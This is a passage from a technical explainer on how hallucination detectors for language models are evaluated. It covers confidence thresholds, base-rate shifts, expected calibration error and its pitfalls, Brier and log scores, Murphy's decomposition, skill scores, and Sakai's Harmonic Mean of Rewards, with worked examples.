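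About 100 labels may be enough to set a confidence threshold if the user is cautious. Li, Miao and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from 1,850 comparisons between two responses, and used each sample to choose the confidence below which Jev would pass a case to GPT-6. They wanted to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. When they relied on the loss measured in the sample, they missed this target in 40–50% of draws, however many labels they used. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, they missed it in about 5% of draws with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each of the two datasets reduced this to 0.6%. However, these were preference judgements, and examples of the two answers were equally easy to find.

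Detectors are harder to tune when hallucinations are rare, because reliability depends on the number of examples in the rarer class. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proves a bound on how far a tuned detector's false-alarm rate can differ from its target on new data. For a detector with two thresholds and ten candidate values for each, the bound is √(log 100 / n), where n is the size of the rarer class. With 50 hallucinated outputs, the bound is 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,840 hallucinated outputs, or nearly 37,000 labelled outputs if 5% contain a hallucination. This is a worst case and fewer labels will often be enough, but tuning can go wrong even with a lot of data. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) simulated a score that carried no information, with a million examples per run. Flagging everything is the best policy for F1 with such a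 score, but when positives were rare, the tuned threshold usually flagged almost nothing, because a few of the highest-scoring examples happened to be positive and this raised the measured F1.

The best policy can change when the base rate of hallucinations changes. Suppose A moves to a setting where only 5% of outputs contain a hallucination, and it still flags 80% of hallucinated outputs and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 hallucinated and 190 sound ones, and clears 10 hallucinated and 760 sound ones. If each check still costs 1 and each released hallucination costs 20, the best policy is now to check the 230 flagged outputs and release the rest, for a total cost of 230 + 10 × 20 = 430. The old policy of checking everything would cost 1,000.

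Calibration on the original benchmark doesn't prevent this. A still gives 0.2 to the outputs it clears, so a user who trusts that number also checks everything, while B's user happens to pay only 430. But A's probabilities are easy to correct if the new base rate is known. The odds of a hallucination have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, so dividing A's odds by 19 turns 0.8 into 0.17 and 0.2 into 0.013, which are the true shares in the new setting. The same correction turns B's 0.99 into 0.84, which is still far too high.

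Finding the new base rate usually takes labels too. In Guo, Deng and colleagues' tests, Jev's average probability differed from the actual share of failures by 12.5 percentage points on the median benchmark. They tried to correct this using only the scores, but that lowered the median F1. Tuning the threshold on ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79 but slightly lowered F1 on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

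Thresholds often fail to transfer between real datasets. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found that every detector needed a higher average threshold on one collection of news summaries than on another. *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (Chandler, Surve and Su, 2024) found that five detectors became substantially less accurate when their thresholds came from other datasets. Earlier studies had tuned each threshold on labeled examples from the same dataset they tested on, which Chandler and colleagues call unrealistic because many users have no such examples.

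In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested 11 detectors on nine datasets. Average accuracy was about 64% when the thresholds came from other datasets, and up to 74% when they came from the same one. The detector with the highest AUROC did not have the highest accuracy. On SummEval, one detector had an AUROC of 0.77 but was right only 21% of the time with a threshold from other datasets. Two others both had an accuracy of 18.4%, which suggests that they gave nearly every summary the same, usually wrong, label.

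*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found an even larger gap using 600 responses from small models. Thresholds tuned on science questions, where 93% of answers were hallucinated, had an F1 of 0.82 on general questions but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only five answers (2.5%) were hallucinated. Most of this gap comes from the different hallucination rates, since flagging every answer would score 0.85 and 0.05. Five hallucinations are also too few to tune a threshold reliably.

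A benchmark can directly test whether tuning a threshold works. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes a threshold to a target hallucination rate among accepted answers, then measures how far the rate on the test data is from that target. If a threshold tuned for 5% gives a 9% rate on the test data, the error is four percentage points. The benchmark averages this error over a range of targets.

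## How is calibration error measured, and when does it mislead?

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a detector is and how often it is right. On a reliability diagram, ECE is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions each point represents.

### Computing ECE

The calculation has four steps:

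1. Record the verdict confidence of each prediction and whether the verdict was right.
2. Group the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width.
3. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, ignoring the sign.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

As a formula,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

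where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc_m is the share of correct verdicts in the bin, and conf_m is the bin's average confidence.

Detectors A, B and C from the previous section judged the same ten outputs. Each detector assigned a single confidence level to all its verdicts, so its verdicts all fall into one bin.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict confidence | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
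| Share of correct verdicts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

ECE reveals B's overconfidence, which accuracy and AUROC did not. But C gets a perfect ECE score even though it assigns 0.5 to every output and so can't distinguish hallucinated outputs from sound ones.

The detector in the first section that assigned 0.37 to every output would also have an ECE of 0. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that any system that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) describes using the same method to manipulate an existing classifier. The classifier's labels and accuracy stay the same and its ECE drops to 0, but its confidence scores no longer carry any information about individual cases.

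*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that expected calibration error (ECE) can be deceptively low whenever confidence collapses into a narrow range near the average accuracy. Something close to this happened in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where models stated a confidence for each claim in their solutions to 100 very hard maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for a small model that Wu and colleagues had trained to report its confidence. But 89% of Gemini's claims were correct, so stating a confidence near 100% every time would have given an error of about 0.11. Gemini's accuracy barely changed with its stated confidence. The small model got only 54% of its claims right, but its confidence separated right claims from wrong ones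 better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against Gemini's 0.72.

### Other ways to summarise the gaps

Averaging can hide a large error that affects few predictions. Suppose 90 of a detector's 100 verdicts are in a perfectly calibrated bin and the other ten are in a bin where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.5. The ECE is only 0.05, but the maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin, is 0.5. The maximum suits users who can't tolerate a large error anywhere on the confidence scale, but it may depend on only a few predictions, as it does here. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports both measures for recent models.

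Root-mean-square calibration error falls between the two. It averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the same example it is 0.16. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses this version, so its calibration errors aren't directly comparable with ECE.

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident, which none of these measures does. It is +0.19 for B, which means overconfidence; a negative value would mean underconfidence. But overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 models guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The actual probabilities came from US life tables. For the narrowest range, the models stated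 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the widest, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. With equal numbers of both questions, the signed gap would be under 7 percentage points, although the average error would be 18 points.

The calibration slope measures whether probabilities are too extreme. It comes from fitting

log-odds of a hallucination = a + b × log-odds of p

to the labelled outputs. If the stated probabilities are right, a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, because the true log-odds change less than the stated ones. B states 0.99 where the true share is 0.8, and 0.01 where it is 0.2, so its slope is 1.39 / 4.60, or 0.30. A has a slope of 1. C has none, because its scores never vary.

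Liu and colleagues found slopes below 1 in 21 of 25 combinations of decision model and hallucination type. One of their models, clef, had a nearly ideal median slope of 0.96, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least four percentage points. The intercept a also matters, because a model with a good slope can still give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

### Calibration of p and of verdict confidence

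ECE can also be computed from the hallucination probability p, by grouping outputs into bins by p and comparing each bin's average p with the share of its outputs that contain a hallucination. Both versions give the same result for A, B and C on the original ten outputs, but they can differ greatly when the base rate changes.

Take the setting from the previous section in which only 5% of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination and A still flags 80% of hallucinated outputs and 20% of sound ones:

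| A's stated p | Outputs | With a hallucination | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (flagged) | 230 | 40 (17%) | 40 (17%) |
| 0.2 (cleared) | 770 | 10 (1.3%) | 760 (98.7%) |

A's verdict confidence is always 0.8, and 800 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct, so the ECE for verdict confidence is still 0. But only 17% of its flags are correct, and the ECE for p is 0.29. As in the first section's reliability diagrams, the errors cancel when both kinds of verdict share a bin. With matching bins, the ECE for verdict confidence can be much lower than the ECE for p but never higher.

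The slope doesn't reveal the problem either. The change in base rate shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so the slope b stays at 1 and only the intercept changes, from 0 to −2.94.

Real detectors can have a similar imbalance. When Liu and colleagues tested gpt-6-luna on whether responses fit a supplied context, it missed 2% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 70% of the sound ones. Given the dataset's mix of hallucinated and sound responses, about 43% of its flags were right, compared with 96% of its "sound" verdicts. Its overall confidence was 31 points above its accuracy, but that figure doesn't describe either type of verdict well.

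Researchers don't always make clear which version of calibration error they use. Michael and colleagues also showed models ready-made answers from HaluEval and asked how likely each was to be correct. They compared the average probability the models gave with the share of answers that were correct, which was fixed at 52% regardless of the models' replies. A model that gave 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.1 to every hallucinated one would have a signed gap between the two figures close to zero, and so would a model that did the reverse.

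Some researchers use class-wise ECE, which averages the calibration errors computed separately for each label. With only two labels, this is the same as ECE for p, since any overestimate of "hallucinated" is an equal underestimate of "sound". With more labels, the average can hide one that is badly calibrated, as *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found on synthetic data with four labels. A benchmark covering several types of hallucination would do better to report the error for each type.

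### Bins and small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss miscalibration entirely when the bins are too wide. Suppose a detector gives 50 verdicts a confidence of 0.71, of which 45 are right, and another 50 a confidence of 0.79, of which 30 are right. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 verdicts fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall in separate bins. The detector is underconfident by 0.19 on the first group and overconfident by 0.19 on the second, so the ECE is 0.19.

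Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, but it can raise it by chance alone, because narrower bins contain fewer predictions. A detector that always assigns 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time will rarely get exactly 80% of a small sample right. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. On ten outputs, the expected ECE of this perfectly calibrated detector is 0.097. It falls to 0.032 with 100 outputs and 0.010 with 1,000. If the confidences instead vary slightly around 0.8, so that the 1,000 outputs fall into ten bins of 100, it rises again to about 0.03. A's score of 0 on ten outputs was therefore lucky, and B's 0.19 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

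This upward bias can also distort comparisons between models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the standard calculation may overstate the error more for one model than for another, so the better-calibrated model may not get the lower score. The paper proposes a debiased ECE, which treats the accuracy measured in each bin as a noisy estimate, simulates how large a gap the noise would add, and subtracts that amount.

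Another partial remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of predictions. This helps because confidence scores are usually bunched together. Verdict confidence never falls below 0.5, so if ten equal-width bins run from 0 to 1, the lower half of the scale is unused. Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more, so most of them would fall in a single bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found consistently less bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins on three datasets. The best number of bins depended on the sample size, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises an upper bound on the bias.

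Smooth ECE uses no bins. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all predictions, giving nearby ones more weight according to a bell-shaped curve. A small change in confidence therefore cannot push a prediction across a bin border and change the score abruptly, which is useful when models state round numbers. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences that non-reasoning models gave for their lifespan guesses were multiples of 5%, so many would sit exactly on the border between two bins. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports smooth ECE alongside the ordinary version.

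These problems matter more when the differences being compared are small. In a synthetic test, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* found that changing the number of equal-width bins from 5 to 50 changed ECE by up to 0.02. The ECEs that Liu and colleagues measured ranged from 0.083 to 0.187, and their ranking of the six models stayed the same with 15 bins, with equal-mass bins and with a debiased ECE. Large differences between detectors on thousands of outputs are therefore probably real, but a lead of 0.01 on a few hundred outputs is weak evidence of better calibration.

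### A score for one dataset

A bigger sample doesn't help if the outputs differ from those the detector will judge in use, as in the base-rate example above. Matta and colleagues point out more generally that calibration depends on both the system and the dataset, and that a system can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on parts of it. Their proof uses the subset of wrong answers, where any confidence above zero is too high. That is a harsh test, because nobody could pick out this subset without already knowing the answers. Subsets by topic or source are more relevant, since a user may well have outputs from only one.

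When Liu and colleagues tested five decision models as hallucination detectors, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the model for 15%. A detector's calibration error on one benchmark therefore poorly predicts its calibration error on another.

### Is calibration error a measure of hallucination?

Some researchers use calibration error to gauge how much a model hallucinates. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends expected calibration error (ECE) because entropy scores miss falsehoods that a model repeats with full confidence. ECE can show that a model's confident answers are often wrong, but it can be measured only on questions with known answers, and it can't identify which new answer is false.

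*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) rejects calibration error as a hallucination metric. It criticizes *Humanity's Last Exam*, where most models had calibration errors above 70% at the time. The argument uses the two extreme cases from the first section, in which a model that states 0% confidence in every answer gets a perfect calibration score if all its answers are wrong and the worst score if all are right.

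The counterexamples show that calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates, and the paper proposes penalising wrong answers instead, which a later section covers. They are much weaker objections to using calibration error to evaluate a detector. Suppose a hallucination is simply a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence serves as a detector, with p equal to one minus the confidence. In the first case, the detector gives p = 1 to every answer and every answer is a hallucination, so it deserves its perfect score. In the second, it also gives p = 1 to every answer, but all of them are sound, so it raises a false alarm every time and deserves the worst score. The paper objects that calibration error measures only how well a model estimates its own accuracy after answering, but estimating the accuracy of answers is all a detector is meant to do.

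According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a language model that has only learned to predict text must make some errors if the probabilities with which it generates statements are calibrated in a certain sense. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result is not about the confidence a model reports in its statements, so it does not apply to a separate detector. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the result doesn't justify miscalibration either, since a miscalibrated model may also hallucinate, and without any reliable signal of when it does.

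### Does discrimination matter more?

Yona and colleagues (May 2026) object on different grounds, arguing that removing hallucinations depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is calibrated, but it can remove its errors only by withholding every answer.

To estimate how many correct answers are lost in practice, they also collected AUROCs from published work on factual questions. Most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The simulated model in the first section, which lost 52% of its correct answers in reaching a 5% error rate, was at the low end of this range. At 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95 or more. They advise researchers to move away from ECE and from AUROC alone, and to plot how many correct answers a method loses at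 each error rate.

The argument is right that calibration can't improve discrimination. Recalibrating B reduces its ECE from 0.19 to 0, but B, like A, still can't catch all five hallucinations without flagging all ten outputs. Yet although A and B have the same AUROC, B's user incurred a loss of 25, compared with 10 for A's user, because B's user trusted probabilities that were wrong. Calibration therefore affects whether someone without labelled examples will choose a good threshold, even though discrimination limits how well any threshold can work. The curve that Yona and colleagues recommend shows the trade-offs available to someone who can try every threshold on labelled data, which many users of a detector can't do.

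### Reading calibration beside accuracy

The usual reply to both objections is that calibration error was meant to be read alongside other measures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main one, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. They looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that all gave results on dozens of benchmarks but none reported calibration. Adding it would often take little work, since the calculation needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each case.

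Reporting accuracy as well resolves the clearest problems. It separates the model that is always wrong from the one that is always right, and it shows that C has an accuracy of 0.5 despite its perfect ECE. But it doesn't fully answer the objection from Yona and colleagues. Suppose a fourth detector, D, judges ten outputs. It gives five verdicts with a confidence of 1, all correct, and five with a confidence of 0.6, three of them correct.

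| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC of confidence for right against wrong verdicts | 0.5 | 0.81 |

A user of D can accept the five certain verdicts and send the other five to a person, who will find both errors. A user of A can't tell which verdicts to check, because A gives all ten the same confidence.

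## How does a proper scoring rule reward accuracy and calibration together?

A proper scoring rule can give detectors A and D different scores even though they have the same accuracy and ECE. It gives each output a penalty based on the stated probability and the label, and a benchmark averages these penalties. On average, no stated probability receives a lower penalty than the true one.

Weather forecasters faced this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and "hedging", which meant issuing the forecast that would score best instead of the one they believed. Brier proposed a score that gives no reason to hedge, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

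Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the output contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use, so a published score of 0.3 can be good or bad depending on the formula.

### A short proof

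*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true probability of a hallucination is q, meaning that a share q of similar outputs contain one. A rule is proper if no stated probability p has a lower expected penalty than p = q, and strictly proper if every other p has a higher one.

The Brier score is strictly proper. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p², so the expected penalty is

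q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. If q is 0.8, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 0.8 and 0.196 for stating 0.99.

The absolute error |p − y| looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p, so the lowest point is always at one end. If q is 0.8, stating the truth costs 0.32 and stating 1 costs only 0.20. A team that tuned a detector to this score would end up rounding every probability to 0 or 1. The score also ranks the overconfident detector B (0.206) ahead of the calibrated A (0.32). Gneiting and Raftery show that a close relative, the linear score, has the same fault.

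Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A detector can't raise its expected accuracy by misreporting, but if q is 0.8, its expected accuracy is the same whether it reports 0.51, 0.8 or 0.99. This is why accuracy couldn't separate A from B.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for an honest forecast, plotted against q, is the arch q(1 − q). Always stating some fixed p gives a straight line that touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else, so misreporting has a higher expected penalty than honesty. Any curve that bends the same way produces a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general result of this kind in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version.

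### Scoring the detectors

The other widely used rule is the log score. Its penalty is −log p if the output contains a hallucination and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too.

We can also compute the Brier and log scores from the confidence in each verdict. A correct verdict with confidence c has a Brier penalty of (1 − c)², and a wrong one has a penalty of c². The corresponding log penalties are −log c and −log(1 − c). A has eight correct verdicts and two wrong ones, all with confidence 0.8, so its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

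| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Log score | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

D ranks first and A second on both scores. A beats B because it is better calibrated, and D beats A because its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. C, which gives 0.5 to everything, no longer benefits from its perfect ECE.

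A proper score favours the true probabilities only on average, so on a small test set the less well calibrated detector can score better. Suppose each verdict from A and B independently has an 80% chance of being right. On ten outputs, B gets the better Brier score whenever there are fewer than two errors, which happens 38% of the time. On 100 outputs, B gets the better score less than 1% of the time.

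### Is B worse than knowing nothing?

B does better than C on the Brier score but worse on the log score, because the two rules penalize B's two errors differently. Each error receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.61 under the log score, which has no maximum. A detector that always has a verdict confidence of 0.99 does better than C on the Brier score until about 25% of its verdicts are wrong, but on the log score only until about 15% are wrong. B's error rate of 20% falls between these thresholds.

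Choosing between the Brier and log scores also means choosing how much weight to give users with different thresholds for checking outputs. As an earlier section explained, a user who loses C by checking an output and L by releasing a hallucination should check when the probability of hallucination, p, exceeds C/L. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Schervish, describe a proper score for yes/no events as a weighted combination of the losses at every such threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.05 counts about five times as much as one of 0.5.

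On the ten outputs, B's user does better than C's when the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, C's user checks everything, while B's user releases a harmful hallucination. Above 0.8, a check is nearly as bad as a hallucination, and B's user makes too many checks. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 makes up most of the range, so B scores better when all thresholds count equally. The log score gives more weight to the extremes, where B does worse. It therefore suits a benchmark for hospitals or law firms better than the Brier score does, because a missed hallucination there does far more harm than a check. Estienne and colleagues build their own rules by choosing weights for the penalty for rejecting an answer, which a later section covers.

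A practical drawback of the log score is that one error made with complete certainty makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts are. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football forecaster who states a 0% chance that Brazil will win, and Brazil wins. The log penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is the worst possible but finite. Language models often state round numbers such as 0% and 100%, so a benchmark using the log score has to move these slightly away from 0 and 1 first. The size of the adjustment can affect the ranking, since one confident error gets a penalty of 4.6 if the limit is 1% and 9.2 if it is 0.01%. Wrong labels can also produce large penalties. If an annotator marks a sound output as hallucinated, a detector that correctly gave it a 0.001 probability of hallucination gets a log penalty of 6.9.

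### Splitting the Brier score into parts

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts that help show whether a detector is poorly calibrated or can't separate hallucinated outputs from sound ones. The overall score alone doesn't distinguish between these problems.

Group the outputs by stated probability. Let group k contain a share w of all outputs, with stated probability P and a share f that contain a hallucination, and let b be the base rate of the whole collection. The algebra of the earlier proof, with f in place of q, gives the average penalty within a group as

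(P − f)² + f(1 − f).

The next step is to average this over the groups. The values of f average to b, so the average of f(1 − f) is b(1 − b) minus the variance of f. This gives

Brier score = Σ w(P − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, which measures the squared gaps in a reliability diagram for p. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' hallucination rates differ from the base rate. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The third is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the labels.

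The table shows the formula's results for A, B and C, and for the detector from the first section that gives 0.9 to every hallucinated output and 0.7 to every sound one. Half the outputs are hallucinated in each case.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
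| 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same resolution, so they differ only in calibration. The last two rows show why the parts of the score are worth reporting alongside the total. C and the 0.9/0.7 detector have the same Brier score, but C is useless, while recalibration would make the other a perfect detector with a score of 0.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to decompose a score, which also works for other scores. It compares three sets of probabilities: the original probabilities, the recalibrated probabilities, and the base rate stated for every output. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated probabilities score than the base rate. For B under the log score, the calibration error is 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43 and the resolution is 0.69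 − 0.50 = 0.19. B does worse than the base rate because its calibration error is larger than its resolution. Under the Brier score, B's calibration error of 0.036 is smaller than its resolution of 0.09.

The split becomes less reliable when a detector gives many different scores. If every output has its own score, every group has one member, and f is always 0 or 1. Resolution is then at its maximum, and the entire Brier score counts as calibration error, even for a good detector. The usual remedy is to bin similar scores, but then the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score of the original probabilities. Siegert's method avoids this mismatch and allows smoother recalibration, such as logistic regression, in place of bins.

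The split also depends on whether predictions are grouped by p or by verdict confidence, although the total is the same. With verdict confidence, the event is a correct verdict, and A's score of 0.16 splits into 0 − 0 + 0.16, while D's score of 0.12 splits into 0 − 0.04 + 0.16. The middle term shows directly that D's confidence helps identify its errors and A's does not. But the last term depends on the detector's accuracy instead of the benchmark's labels, so a table of results should state which version it uses.

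### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Outcome uncertainty makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between datasets. A detector that states the base rate for every output scores 0.25 if half the outputs contain a hallucination, but 0.0475 if only 5% do. This useless detector gets a much better raw score on the second dataset than A gets on the first. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they come from the same set of cases.

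A skill score tries to correct for this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (detector's score / reference's score).

The reference is usually the base rate. A perfect detector has a skill of 1, the reference has a skill of 0, and a detector that does worse than the reference has negative skill. On the original ten outputs, the Brier skill is 0.36 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C.

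When A moves to the setting from earlier sections in which only 5% of outputs contain a hallucination, its raw Brier score doesn't change at all:

| | Brier score | Score for stating the base rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% hallucinated | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A, 5% hallucinated | 0.16 | 0.0475 | −2.37 |
| A corrected for the new base rate, 5% hallucinated | 0.043 | 0.0475 | 0.10 |

The skill score shows that A's uncorrected probabilities are far worse than stating 5% each time. But the score also depends on the base rate, because when hallucinations are rare, it is harder to improve on a forecast that always states the base rate. Even after the correction, A's skill is only 0.10, although its AUROC is still 0.8. A skill of 0.10 on one benchmark can therefore reflect a better detector than a skill of 0.30 on another.

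The maximum skill score of 1 can also mislead, because reaching it requires certainty about every output. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that a perfect score is often unattainable for probability forecasts.

Skill scores are also generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, even when the underlying score is proper. Dividing by the reference's score, which depends on the outcomes, changes how much each possible outcome counts. In an extreme case, a test has one output and a fixed reference forecast of 0.05 for the probability of hallucination. The reference's penalty is 0.0025 if the output is sound and 0.9025 if it is hallucinated, so a given error lowers the skill score far more when the output is sound. If the true probability of hallucination is 0.2, stating 0.0007 gives the best expected skill. Murphy showed that for the Brier score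 the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it is a minor concern on a benchmark with thousands of outputs. A benchmark can avoid the problem completely by dividing by a constant set in advance.

### The Harmonic Mean of Rewards

Some researchers want a score that treats overconfidence and underconfidence as separate problems. In 2024, Sakai, in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, proposed the Harmonic Mean of Rewards (HMR) for systems that give one confidence with each answer. It has two parts:

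- R_O = 1 − the average confidence in wrong answers.
- R_U = the average confidence in right answers.

If there are no wrong answers, R_O is 1, and if there are no right answers, R_U is 1. The two combine as

HMR = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U),

with a value of 0 if both parts are 0. Higher is better. The harmonic mean favours a balance, so two rewards of 0.5 give 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18. Sakai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems*, explain the motive. Training a system to be less overconfident may make it underconfident, and then users can't rely on its correct answers.

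Sakai sets three axioms for a score of this kind:

1. Lowering the confidence in a right answer must not improve the score.
2. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer must not improve the score.
3. Doing both must make the score strictly worse.

HMR satisfies all three requirements, and ECE satisfies none. Sakai's example has nine answers in three bins. The first bin contains two right answers and one wrong one, all with a confidence of 0.4. Accuracy in the bin is 0.67, so the bin is underconfident by 0.27. If the confidence in the wrong answer rises to 0.6, the bin's average confidence rises to 0.47 and the gap shrinks to 0.20. The only change is more confidence in a wrong answer, so the score should get worse. But ECE over all nine answers improves, falling from 0.178 to 0.156, while HMR, for which higher is better, falls from 0.557 to 0.489.

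This is a weakness of ECE, but Sakai doesn't define overconfidence and underconfidence in the usual way. Sakai counts any confidence in a wrong answer as overconfidence, even when that confidence is well calibrated. In the original version of the example, R_O is 0.5 and R_U is 0.629, so Sakai calls the system more overconfident than underconfident. By the usual definition the system is underconfident, because its average confidence is 0.6, its accuracy is 0.78, and its confidence is below its accuracy in every bin.

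### Does the Brier score fail the axioms?

Sakai reports that the Brier score fails all three axioms too. The counterexample uses questions with six possible answers and the many-class form of the score, which adds up the squared differences between each answer's assigned probability and its true value (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and one wrong answer has 0.4, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the right answer's probability drops to 0.5 and the other five answers get 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. The score improves even though confidence in the right answer fell, because the remaining probability is spread more evenly.

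The football forecasts in *Who has the best probabilities?* show the same effect. One forecaster gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of drawing. Another gave it a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Brazil won, but the second forecaster got a slightly better Brier score. The log score favoured the first forecaster because it uses only the probability given to the actual result.

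Neither example applies to a yes/no event, because the remaining probability can only go to one other outcome. With a single confidence c, the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. Lowering c for a right answer or raising it for a wrong one increases the penalty, so the binary Brier score satisfies all three axioms. In Sakai's six-answer question, the binary penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery prove more generally that, setting aside infinite penalties, any strictly proper score for yes/no events rewards a higher probability if the event happens and a lower one if it doesn't. HMR was designed for answers with one confidence and a right-or-wrong label, and the binary Brier score applies to those same answers, so the axioms give no reason to prefer HMR.

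### HMR rewards misreporting

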